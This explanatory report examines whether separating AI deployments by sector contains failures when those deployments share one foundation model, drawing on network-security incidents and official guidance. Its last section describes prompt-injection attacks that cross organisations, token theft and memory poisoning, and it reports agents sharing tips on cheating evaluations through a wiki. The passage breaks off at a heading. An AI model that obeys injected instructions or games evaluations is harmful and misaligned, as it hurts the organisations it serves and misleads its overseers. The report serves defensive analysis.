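# Sector segmentation of AI deployments that share a foundation model

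## What sector segmentation separates and what it leaves shared

In sector segmentation of AI deployments, organisations keep the AI systems of one part of the economy apart from those of another, in the hope that a failure in one place stays there. For example, a hospital, a bank, an electricity grid operator and a tax office each run their own computer network, on which staff work with an AI assistant. The hospital's assistant drafts discharge letters and books scans, the bank's reviews loan files, the grid operator's reads maintenance logs and suggests switching schedules, and the tax office's picks out returns for audit. No assistant can open another organisation's files, but all four run on the same base model. A base model is a trained foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI system) from which developers make many deployments through further training, written instructions or added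 software. The company that trains such a model, or serves it to customers, is the provider.

Each of the four is a segment, meaning a group of AI deployments, here those of one sector, whose network access, credentials, data and tools are separate from those of other groups. A real healthcare sector would include hundreds of hospitals, but one deployment per sector is enough to show the difficulty. Segmentation can keep someone who steals a password at the bank from reaching the other three deployments, but it can't contain a flaw in the model's training, because all four use the same model.

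### The layers of a deployment

Any such assistant is built on training data, the text, code and images from which the model learned. Training on this data sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The provider then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, decline some requests and generally behave like an assistant. Someone may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular use, such as assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes.

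The model's weights usually run on the provider's servers, where the provider can install new weights, a new filter or a new standing instruction. Gateway software often sits between those servers and the customer. It routes requests to models, holds access keys and logs the traffic. The layers above it are the customer's own application, the tools the application can call, the credentials that let those tools into other systems, and the stored data. An agent is an assistant that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a company database. How far an agent's actions reach depends mostly on its tools and credentials.

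Customers get a model in roughly three ways. Customers who use a common API (application programming interface) all send requests to the same servers. In a dedicated cloud, the provider or a cloud company runs the model on machines reserved for one customer or one kind of customer. A customer with a disconnected copy holds the weights and runs them on its own machines, with no link to the provider.

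"Shared" can mean that two organisations use one running system or that each runs its own copy of the same design. A break-in at a shared server exposes everyone who uses it, while a design flaw is present in every copy, however far apart the copies are. The table distinguishes between these two meanings.

| Layer | Common API | Dedicated cloud | Disconnected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shared | Shared | Shared, apart from what the customer adds |
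| Weights | Same weights, same servers | Separate copy, same design | Separate copy, same design at the start |
| Post-training | Shared | Mostly shared | Provider's part shared, customer's fine-tuning separate |
| Provider's servers | Shared | Separate | Separate (customer's own machines) |
| Updates | Same source, about the same time | Same source, sometimes later | Same source, only when the customer installs them |
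| Gateway software | Separate copies, often one product | Separate copies, often one product | Separate copies, often one product |
| Customer's application | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Tools and credentials | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Stored data | Separate, except what the provider keeps | Separate | Separate |

The top three rows barely change from left to right. A dedicated cloud or a disconnected copy mainly adds separation in the middle of the stack, at the servers and the updates. Customers can separate the application, tools and credentials under any of the three arrangements, but they have to do that work themselves.

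Stored data is less separate under a common API than a customer might assume, because the provider may keep a record of the traffic. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched its strongest models in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of everything customers sent to them, including traffic through other companies' platforms, in order to catch attacks. Anthropic promised to log all human access and to delete nearly everything after 30 days. Under those terms, one company would still hold a month of requests from both the hospital and the bank.

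Updates are a problem for customers too. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of how little control financial firms may have over changes that outside vendors make, often at short notice. If the four organisations in the example all use the common API, one such change can alter all four assistants in the same week, at a time none of the organisations chose.

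An outside company can't push a bad update overnight to a disconnected copy of a model. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US government agencies run Nvidia's openly available Nemotron models on air-gapped systems, which have no network link to unsecured networks. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. But an outside company can't push a fix overnight either, so a known flaw may stay in an isolated copy long after the provider has repaired it elsewhere. Two agencies that start from the same Nemotron weights also start with the same weaknesses, even if they later train their copies on different data.

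### Two routes to a wide failure

The blast radius of a failure is everything that could be harmed when one component fails or an attacker takes it over. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the hospital's assistant obeys it while summarising the letter. The blast radius covers the records the assistant can open, the orders it can place and the people it can write to. If the assistant also holds a login for the bank's payment portal, the blast radius includes part of the bank.

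Spread occurs when a failure starts in one segment and travels to another over a connection between them. Cutting connections is the obvious remedy, but it is rarely possible to cut them all, since the hospital has to send bills and the bank has to report interest payments to the tax office. Segments that must exchange something can use a conduit, a term from industrial network security for a permitted and controlled connection. Segments can also depend on each other in ways that aren't digital. If the grid operator's assistant helps cause a blackout, the hospital loses power however well the two networks are separated.

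In a common-cause failure, several segments fail because of one shared source, even if nothing connects them to each other. For example, a faulty update from the model provider can cause a hospital's assistant to misread doses and a bank's to misread loan amounts within hours, even if the two organisations have never exchanged a message. An investigator who looked only at the network logs would find two unrelated incidents.

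It also matters whether the system is misaligned or compromised. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, without any outside interference. A compromised system is one that an outside attacker has altered, deceived or taken over, as with the referral letter. As a rough first guess, compromise spreads between deployments, while misalignment affects them all at once. An attacker typically gets into one organisation and then needs a connection to reach others, whereas an unintended aim produced by the provider's training is present in all four deployments from the start.

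The pairing has exceptions in both directions. A compromise can have a common cause, as when an attacker tampers with the shared weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Misalignment can also produce spread. The bank's own fine-tuning might go wrong and give only the bank's assistant an aim that nobody wanted, and that assistant might then misuse its conduit to the tax office.

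Common-cause failure is possible when systems share a component and therefore its weaknesses. Researchers call such a population of systems a monoculture, and the four assistants are a small one. The danger depends on error correlation, the degree to which two systems fail on the same cases. Two assistants with the same weights but different instructions, tools and fine-tuning might fail on the same inputs or on quite different ones. If the inputs differ, sharing a base model is less risky than it seems. Error correlation has to be measured because the diagram of layers doesn't show it.

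The central question is how much sector segmentation limits the damage from a misaligned or compromised system, counting both spread and common-cause failure. Its effect on spread depends on how many conduits remain between sectors and what can pass through them. Separate networks cannot remove the shared source of a common-cause failure. At best they limit what each of the four failing assistants can reach inside its own sector, which may still be worth a good deal. There is no established literature for or against the strategy under this name. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as network security and the study of monocultures, and not all of it applies equally well to AI.

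### Sector and government editions

Partial forms of segmentation are already on sale, and providers often sell them as editions for a sector. The name covers rather different things.

Government editions go furthest in separating the middle layers. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's internal AI platform. It runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure, the data stays inside the government environment, and OpenAI does not train its public or commercial models on that data. These measures concern servers and stored data. OpenAI also mentions safeguards "at the model and platform level" but does not say whether the weights differ from those commercial customers use.

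The same platform also shows that an organisation can mix models within one segment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, reports that GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only a military version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, when the platform had 1.7 million users. The four organisations in the running example have separate platforms and one base model, while GenAI.mil has one platform and models from three companies. A flaw in Gemini's weights would leave ChatGPT and Grok working, but a fault in the platform could make all three unavailable.

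Other US agencies can use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services for security. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that the company's latest GPT-5.6 models had become available this way, weeks after one of them was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. Such authorisation is mainly a judgement about how a company runs and protects a service, so it gives an agency much less reason to be confident about how the model will behave.

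The editions for hospitals and banks mostly add software and services on top of the model. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was making tailored versions of Claude for health care, finance and the life sciences. For health care, the tailoring consisted of connectors to standard sources such as the US Medicare coverage database and the international list of diagnosis codes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, Anthropic said at the launch, "These are not new models or even new products," and described the offer as a set of connectors. Anthropic says the finance edition likewise adds ready-made links to market data and company platforms, higher usage limits and help with setup. By default, Anthropic does not train its generative models on the customer's data.

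A hospital and a bank that bought these two editions would therefore have different tools and separate data, but the same underlying models. They would also be less segmented than before in one respect, because each connector adds a path between the assistant and an outside system. Most of these paths lead to reference databases, where the danger is probably small. The label "for Healthcare" is not evidence that anything beneath the tools and data is reserved for health care.

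OpenAI's counterpart may separate sectors one layer deeper, in the model's post-training. ChatGPT for Healthcare runs on GPT-5 models that OpenAI says it built for health care and evaluated with physicians (Axios, *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026). If "built for health care" means separate post-training, a hospital on this service and a bank on ordinary GPT-5 would use differently post-trained models that still share most of their earlier training. Hospitals can also manage their own encryption keys, which separates stored data more firmly than a contract does.

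### One model with two sets of safeguards

The clearest case of separation between deployments that share a model is based on access rather than sector. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

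The arrangement dates from the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic explained that the safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead. In the early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed essentially as Mythos did. Anthropic also planned a biology programme with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on, which would make three settings for one set of weights. In the running example, the grid operator's security team might have Mythos, a research group at the hospital the biology setting, and the bank and the tax office plain Fable. The same model would answer nearly all their requests, even though their contracts would name different products.

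Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can share faults because they share an underlying model. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the model is the same. Microsoft (2026), which resells the models, describes the same reasoning for version 5.2. The inference is sensible, but it also means that if the assessment missed an unwanted tendency in Mythos, Fable very probably has it too. Fable's extra classifiers look for misuse by users, which is a different problem. The two editions were also exposed to the same legal risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that a single government order in June took both away from every customer at once.

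Buying through different sellers may not separate deployments much either. Microsoft's price list for its Foundry catalogue marks Fable 5.2 as "Hosted on Anthropic". A bank that buys the model from Microsoft and a hospital that buys it from Anthropic would have different invoices and account managers, but could well depend on the same provider's servers.

### How many organisations share a provider

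The running example assumes that four sectors have settled on one model. The best recent figures for checking that assumption cover only finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. Of the 615 that answered the question about foundation models, 69% used OpenAI's, 47% used Google's and 32% used Anthropic's. The overlap extends to the regulators who are supposed to notice trouble, 48% of whom used OpenAI, compared with 76% of the financial firms.

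Respondents could name several providers, and the published counts average nearly three per respondent, so a firm that uses OpenAI does not necessarily depend on it. Firms that share a provider may also use different models. In the Cambridge report, economists from the Bank for International Settlements put the top five providers' share at over 80% of the foundation models in use, while counting the mentions in the report gives a little under 70%. The market is concentrated by either figure, but it is not a pure monoculture.

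British official figures are older and support the same conclusion less strongly. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three outside suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model providers firms reported and 73% of the cloud providers. Foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses at the time, so much of the AI in British banks had no shared base model. The foundation-model share has probably risen a lot since. In June 2026 a workshop of the Bank of England consortium, drawing on an informal survey of its leads' professional contacts, traced the concentration mainly to the model and computing layers, where firms have few alternatives. Separating networks leaves those layers shared.

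None of this shows how many hospitals, grid operators or tax offices rely on the same few models as the banks. Even within finance, supervisors mostly don't know which firms rely on which suppliers. Only a fraction of the regulators in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey collect data on the outside AI suppliers of the firms they oversee, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

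## How network segmentation limits the spread of an intrusion

Security engineers have worked for decades to limit the spread of intrusions, mostly by dividing computer networks into parts so that an intruder who gets into one part has trouble reaching the next. An AI assistant runs on ordinary computers and logs in to ordinary databases, so much of what engineers know about networks also applies to AI deployments.

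### How an intruder moves from machine to machine

Suppose a clerk in the hospital's billing office opens an email attachment, and a hidden program in it gives an outsider control of the clerk's computer. The computer may hold nothing worth stealing. Its value to the intruder is its position inside the network, and a typical intrusion continues roughly like this:

1. The intruder scans the network to see which other machines answer and what software they run.
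2. They search the clerk's computer for passwords and login tokens, including any that a technician left behind while repairing it.
3. They log in to a second machine with the technician's password, or break into it through a software flaw that nobody has patched.
4. They repeat the search from the new machine until they find an administrator's password. In a Windows network the best prize is a domain controller, a server that checks who may log in to what.
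5. With an administrator's rights, they copy the patient records, encrypt the servers or do whatever else they came for.

Engineers call an intruder's travel from one machine to the next lateral movement. It is one of the most common things attackers do once they are inside, according to the US National Security Agency's guide *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024). A worm, a program that copies itself between machines, can spread in much the same way without a person directing it. Every move requires a connection to the next machine and a way into it, and each barrier removes at least one of these.

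### What each barrier does

A network is flat if every machine in it can contact every other. The oldest remedy is to split the network into subnets, groups of machines with their own range of addresses, and to put a firewall between them. The firewall checks traffic against a list of rules about its source, destination and service. If the hospital puts its billing office and its scanners in different subnets, the intruder on the clerk's computer can still attack the rest of the billing office, but the firewall drops anything they send to the scanners.

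IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, organizes a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and all traffic between zones has to pass through a conduit. Part of the benefit is that engineers have to record every conduit and what it may carry, so any unrecorded link is a fault even if nobody has misused it.

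Firewalls also need a rule for traffic that nobody thought about. They can pass everything except what someone has forbidden (default-allow) or block everything except what someone has approved (default-deny). Under default-deny, a forgotten rule blocks legitimate traffic until a colleague reports it, rather than leaving a path open to an intruder.

Microsegmentation makes the segments much smaller, sometimes down to a single server or application. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of a data centre whose servers all sit in one segment, where any compromised office computer might reach them. After microsegmentation, each server can contact only the servers it needs for its work. This requires writing and maintaining more rules, and CISA acknowledges that coarse segments are simpler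 to manage.

In a zero trust design, a machine's location in the network no longer makes it trusted. The US standards body NIST set out the approach in its Special Publication 800-207 in 2020, and CISA describes how such a system handles a single request. A user asks for a record through an enforcement point, a gate in front of the database. The gate forwards the request to a decision point, along with details of the user, device and connection. The decision point may check other sources, such as the health of the device or recent threat reports, before applying the organisation's rules. It records its decision and returns it to the gate, which admits or refuses the user. The system can repeat the check during the session. A stolen password might therefore fail when an intruder tries it at night from an unknown laptop, but it may well work from the clerk's own computer during office hours.

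Most of these barriers lose much of their value if one administrator's account works on both sides. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published with four other US departments and agencies, therefore advises operators not to connect a plant's login system to the office's. Operational technology is equipment, such as valves, turbines and circuit breakers, that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies point to Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that steals login databases from office networks. If a plant shares accounts with its office, the attackers can use those databases to get into the plant.

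An air gap is the most drastic barrier. Operators who need data from an isolated plant can install a data diode, whose hardware lets information flow in only one direction. For remote maintenance, they can set up a jump host, a single well-guarded machine that every outside engineer must connect through. But people carry files across air gaps on memory sticks and misconfigure subnets. CISA and its partners warn operators not to buy equipment whose security depends on isolation alone.

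### Counting the machines an intruder can reach

To estimate the harm a badly configured conduit could allow, suppose an intruder controls one machine in a network of 1,000. Assume, pessimistically, that they can eventually take over every machine they have a path to.

In a flat network of 1,000 machines, an intruder who controls one machine can reach the other 999. If the owner splits the network into ten closed segments of 100, the intruder can reach only 99. Suppose the owner then adds a conduit so that a billing server in segment A can send invoices to a server in segment B, but someone carelessly writes a rule that lets any machine in either segment connect to any machine in the other. An intruder who starts in A or B can now reach 199 other machines, while one who starts in any of the other eight segments can still reach only 99.

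Suppose a network of N machines is divided into groups whose members can all reach one another. If the intruder is equally likely to start on any machine, the average number of machines they compromise, including the first, is the sum of n²/N over all the groups, where n is the number of machines in each group.

| Network | Calculation | Average machines lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1,000² / 1,000 | 1,000 |
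| Ten closed segments of 100 | 10 × 100² / 1,000 | 100 |
| The same, with A and B joined by mistake | (200² + 8 × 100²) / 1,000 | 120 |
| One segment of 550 and nine of 50, all closed | (550² + 9 × 50²) / 1,000 | 325 |

One mistake between two ordinary segments adds fairly little risk on average, so the owner keeps most of the benefit. But if the misconfigured rule is on a management server that connects to all ten segments, the intruder can reach 999 machines again. Nine misconfigured conduits in a chain, A to B to C and so on, have the same effect. The last row of the table shows that the number of segments is a poor guide to risk by itself, because most of the risk lies in the largest segment.

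These figures are upper limits, because some machines within reach will have no flaw the intruder can use, and the defenders may notice in time. Even a correctly configured conduit carries some risk, because an intruder who takes over the billing server in A might find a flaw in the one service that server can contact in B.

### Target and Maersk

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which Senate Commerce Committee staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, traces the entry to a contractor, the Pennsylvania refrigeration firm Fazio Mechanical Services. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management, and the thieves stole its login with infected emails. They entered Target's network on 12 November, tested their malware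 on a few cash registers from 15 November and had it on most of Target's registers by the end of the month. They sent out 11 gigabytes of data over two weeks, starting on 2 December. They also took names, addresses and other contact details for up to 70 million customers.

It is still unclear from that account how the thieves got from a billing system to the cash registers, but apparently little stood in their way. Days after the breach, Target hired security testers from Verizon. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained their confidential report, which Target would neither confirm nor deny was genuine. The internal network was flat, and the testers found no controls that limited their access to any system. They took over a set of deli scales and used it to communicate directly with cash registers in a different store. Within a week they had also cracked 86% of about 547,000 internal passwords.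 Target's external defenses were fairly strong by February 2014, when Verizon attacked its systems from the internet and failed to get into any of them.

Target's security failed in another way besides the lack of segmentation. Its detection software raised an alarm each time the thieves installed the program that carried data out, but according to the Senate Commerce Committee, the security team did not react. Target had passed its payment-card security certification two months before the theft.

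The Danish shipping company Maersk lost far more of its network, and much faster, in June 2017. According to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence hid the NotPetya malware in updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80% of businesses in Ukraine used. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. NotPetya combined two tools. EternalBlue, which matches the third step of the hospital example, broke into unpatched Windows machines. Mimikatz, which matches the second step, pulled passwords out of a machine's memory, which let the malware log in to patched machines as well.

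NotPetya was crippling Maersk's offices and ports around the world within minutes. It paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, though some employees reportedly thought that was too low. The company had to reinstall 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, as CIO Dive reported, and did so in ten days. Full recovery took nearly two months.

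Maersk's IT executives had already warned of "insufficient network segmentation". The company had planned and budgeted a redesign, but the work did not count towards the executives' pay and nobody carried it out.

The backups failed for a related reason. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers and relied on each to restore the others, a plan that fails if they all go down together. The only one that survived was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office from the network before the malware arrived. Staff carried its data to Britain by hand, via Nigeria.

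Steinberg and colleagues judge that the damage would have been much smaller if Maersk's machines had not all been on one network. This is plausible given how the malware spread. Internal barriers would not have protected the computer in Odessa, because the malware arrived in an update from a trusted supplier, as it did at many other companies.

### The line behind the firewall at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a connection that bypassed the company's firewall. Slammer spread by sending small packets to random addresses, exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. According to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2003), the firewall blocked the port Slammer used. But a consultant had a leased data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's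 company, then spread over that line into the corporate network and from there to the plant network.

The plant lost its safety parameter display at 4:50 p.m. for nearly five hours, and its process computer at 5:13 p.m. for just over six. Operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, a regulator told CBS News, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. The worm did not affect the control and protection functions, and the reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its lid.

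OODA Loop (2003) reported that plant staff had believed the firewall protected their network. The NRC had warned operators about this kind of bypass in February 2002. The company's IT department dealt with the warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what it had done. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had issued a patch six months before the worm. After the incident, Davis-Besse began requiring a record of every external connection and put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks.

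The damage was limited partly because the safety display had an analogue backup, which kept working. Slammer could infect only devices that ran Microsoft's database, so the backup's different design gave it a kind of protection that another firewall would not have.

### How much segmentation shrinks a breach

The three incidents can't show by what factor segmentation reduces the size of the average breach. Target and Maersk had little internal segmentation, and at Davis-Besse the worm bypassed the barrier. Famous breaches are also a biased sample, because when segmentation works, the damage may be limited to one PC and never reach the news.

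It is also hard to separate the effect of a flat network from the effects of other security weaknesses. Some of Maersk's servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and Target had weak passwords and unpatched systems. A company that segments its network carefully probably patches it carefully too. A fair study would compare intrusions at companies with similar patching and monitoring but different segmentation. Insurers and breach investigation firms may be best placed to do it.

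Much of the evidence offered is weaker than that. CISA argues for microsegmentation from how it works, and the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an intruder who can reach fewer systems has fewer ways to spread. In a survey that TechTarget describes, 43% of respondents said they used zero trust to eliminate lateral movement, and more than 63% used it against unauthorised remote access. Those answers show what companies want from the technology. A vendor's press release on Business Wire promotes a survey of 145 IT and security professionals about the benefits of microsegmentation, but the survey collects opinions and the vendor has a product to sell.

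There is good reason to think segmentation limits the spread of an intrusion, but weaker evidence for how much damage it prevents. The tenfold reduction in the counting example is in the number of machines, and damage is not spread evenly across machines. Most of the harm at Target came from cash registers, so an intruder who started in a segment full of them would not have needed to go further.

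### The same barriers around an AI deployment

Each barrier has a rough counterpart for an AI assistant. The pairings in the table are analogies, though official guidance supports several of them.

| Network barrier | Counterpart for an AI deployment | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet and firewall | A separate server or account, with its own data store | The assistant cannot open payroll files |
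| Zone and conduit | A written list of permitted exchanges, each in a fixed format | Bills go to the bank as amounts and account numbers, without free text |
| Default-deny | Every tool stays off until someone approves it | The assistant can book scans but cannot send email |
| Microsegmentation | Separate credentials, memory and tools for each task | The assistant that reads referral letters cannot place orders |
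| Zero trust | A check on every tool call, under the assistant's own identity | A request fails if the patient is not on the ward |
| Air gap or data diode | A disconnected model, or a one-way feed of data to the assistant | The assistant sees copies of scanner readings but has no path to the scanner |

Credentials deserve the most attention. If the hospital's assistant works under a doctor's login, an intruder who takes over the assistant can reach everything the doctor can open, and nobody reading the access records can tell whether the doctor or the assistant opened a file. Giving the assistant its own account with limited access solves both problems. An installer who used the same administrator password to set up assistants at both the hospital and the bank would create a path like Fazio's, but between sectors.

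An intrusion can spread through shared memory, which is easy to overlook. Some assistants keep notes between sessions or search a store of past documents. If two deployments share such a store, text that an attacker plants through one can appear in the other, even if network diagrams show no connection between them. Each segment therefore needs its own store and a way to inspect and clear it.

Logs help defenders find an intrusion, but they also contain copies of prompts and answers. A log service that collects logs from several segments holds data from all of those segments in one place, and a careless administrator could leave it with a network path back into each of them. CISA and its partners recommend that industrial plants push logs out of the plant network without allowing any control in the other direction, and the same arrangement would suit an AI deployment.

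Outbound access matters because a thief has to get the data out as well as find it. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested that a list of approved destinations could have blocked the uploads from Target, and a similar list can limit where an assistant sends files. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the list has to include the provider, so the four organisations in the running example would all keep a conduit open to the same company. That puts the provider in the same position as the server in the counting example that connected to every segment, which was where the dangerous mistake occurred.

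Text is also harder to filter than network traffic. A firewall can close a port, but a conduit that carries free text to an agent can carry instructions too.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems

The most detailed official advice on these network barriers is for power stations, water works and similar plants. CISA and eight other cybersecurity agencies, from seven countries in all, published it in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

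The agencies place AI uses on the Purdue model, a standard ranking of industrial equipment from level 0 (sensors and motors) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might detect a failing pump. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data the plant has exported. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

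Their main advice on separation is to push data out of the plant to the AI system and never to give that system lasting access inwards. If data has to cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that someone audits. They also want operators to do the following:

- give the AI system an identity in the logs that differs from those of staff and ordinary machines
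- record traffic to and from it, and track outgoing data by device and identity
- keep a person in the loop before it changes anything in the plant
- have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if it fails.

Under these rules, the grid operator's assistant would read copies of the maintenance logs on the office network and propose a switching schedule, and an engineer would enter the changes. An attacker who took over the assistant could not use it to open a circuit breaker, but could have it propose a harmful schedule that the engineer might approve. The agencies worry that staff who rely on AI will lose manual skills and miss what the AI misses, which would weaken the human check over time.

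The guidance also covers industrial devices with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Replacing a controller can therefore give a plant a new external link, like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors where the models run, whether the product can work on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and how to switch the AI features off.

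The April 2026 guide covers industrial networks in general. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) noted that zones and conduits are among the guide's priorities. CISA and its partners call segmentation one of the most effective controls industrial plants have, and ask operators to design each zone so that it can keep running without outside networks. A control room that can't work without a cloud-hosted assistant would not meet that goal. The agencies also insist on emergency access, because a barrier that locks operators out during an accident is itself a hazard.

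A grid operator could follow both guides fully and still use the same base model as the hospital. In the December guidance, CISA and its partners do ask vendors to tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These warnings would help with a flaw that many plants share, provided the vendor finds it before the flaw causes harm.

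## How AI agents cross the boundaries between sectors

When a hospital's billing server receives an invoice, it reads and stores a few fixed fields, such as the amount, account number and address. If someone has typed "send me the patient list" into the address field, the server stores that text as an address. An agent handling the same invoice might send the list, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Only training leads it to treat some of that text as instructions and the rest as information. Recent models do this fairly well, but training provides a weaker guarantee than a firewall rule.

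An agent also has access to several systems at once. To settle a bill, the hospital's agent may need the patient records, the hospital's email and the bank's payment portal. A firewall can keep these systems from contacting one another, but information can still move between them through the agent, which has a login for each. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, describes this as a version of the confused-deputy problem. In this old computer security problem, a program with wide powers misuses them for someone who lacks them. An agent with broad privileges ends up deciding who may see what, so a persuasive enough user may get data that no access rule would have given them.

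An engineer can block a server's unused ports without affecting its work, but restricting an agent's connections makes it less useful. If a hospital's agent can open only one system, it can still summarise and draft, but a clerk has to move information between systems by hand, which is work the hospital probably bought the agent to save. Staff will therefore keep asking for more connections, usually with good reason.

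### Shared connectors and access tokens

An agent usually logs in to another system with an access token rather than a password. The token is a string of characters that lets in whoever holds it. The system issues it when an administrator approves a connector, and the company that runs the connector stores it. If the hospital and the bank both use that company, a thief who steals the tokens from it can enter both organisations' systems without using any link between them.

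In August 2025 thieves used this route against customers of Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that let the assistant into customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep sales and support records. The thieves stole the tokens and spent about ten days copying records. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that the theft might have reached more than 700 organisations. The thieves also searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

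The attackers did not have to deceive Drift's language model, and the theft would have worked equally well against ordinary software. AI products make this kind of theft more damaging mainly because they need so many access tokens. Segmentation by sector could have helped, but only if Salesloft had stored each sector's tokens separately. A bank that had perfectly isolated its own network would still have lost whatever its Drift token gave access to.

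Limiting where a token could be used protected at least one target. The stolen token failed against Okta, which sells login software, because Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved IP addresses.

### Instructions hidden in documents and email

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, like the referral letter in the hospital example. The same trick can carry an attack from one segment to another:

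1. The attacker sends the hospital a letter that contains a line of text for any AI system that reads it.
2. The hospital's agent summarises the letter and copies the line into the notes on a bill.
3. The bill goes to the bank over an approved conduit.
4. The bank's agent reads the notes, takes the line as an instruction and changes the account that receives the payment.

The attacker never logs in to any system. The firewall between the hospital and the bank correctly allows an ordinary bill from an approved sender.

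In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security showed that the first part of an attack that spreads between organisations through their AI agents could work against a widely used product. It had found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works on a company's emails and files. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak would have exposed one organisation's data to an outsider. For an attack to continue into a second organisation, the first agent has to pass the instructions on and the second has to follow them, so the full attack is less likely to work than either step.

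Success rates for prompt injection vary a lot with the model and the setting. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites an average of 84.3% for mixed attacks in the Agent Security Bench, a 2025 test with ten deployment scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to the present rate, since the tested models are now old and the paper promotes a blockchain platform as the remedy. But an attacker can succeed even at a low rate, because letters containing injected prompts cost almost nothing to send. If one letter in a thousand succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a thousand letters has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

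### Shared memory

When agents have memory, an injected instruction can take effect long after it arrives. Suppose a hospital and a bank use agents from the same software vendor, which lets all its agents read notes from each other's past work. An attacker sends the hospital a letter that gets its agent to record that invoices from a certain supplier need no second check. Months later, the bank's agent finds the note and pays a false invoice. By then the hospital may have deleted the letter.

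For this reason, Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent's memory as a security property in its own right. Cleaning up after an attack is hard because an agent's record of past events is mixed with the information it needs to finish current tasks. Wiping the whole memory destroys months of useful notes, but an administrator who deletes only the suspicious entries may miss some that the attack planted.

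Agents can also share information in places that nobody designed as memory. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used an outside wiki as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in evaluation tasks. All the agents were OpenAI's, so the case doesn't show a crossing between companies. But it does mean that separate memory stores are not enough if agents from different segments can read and write to the same public website.

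### Messages between agents of different organisations

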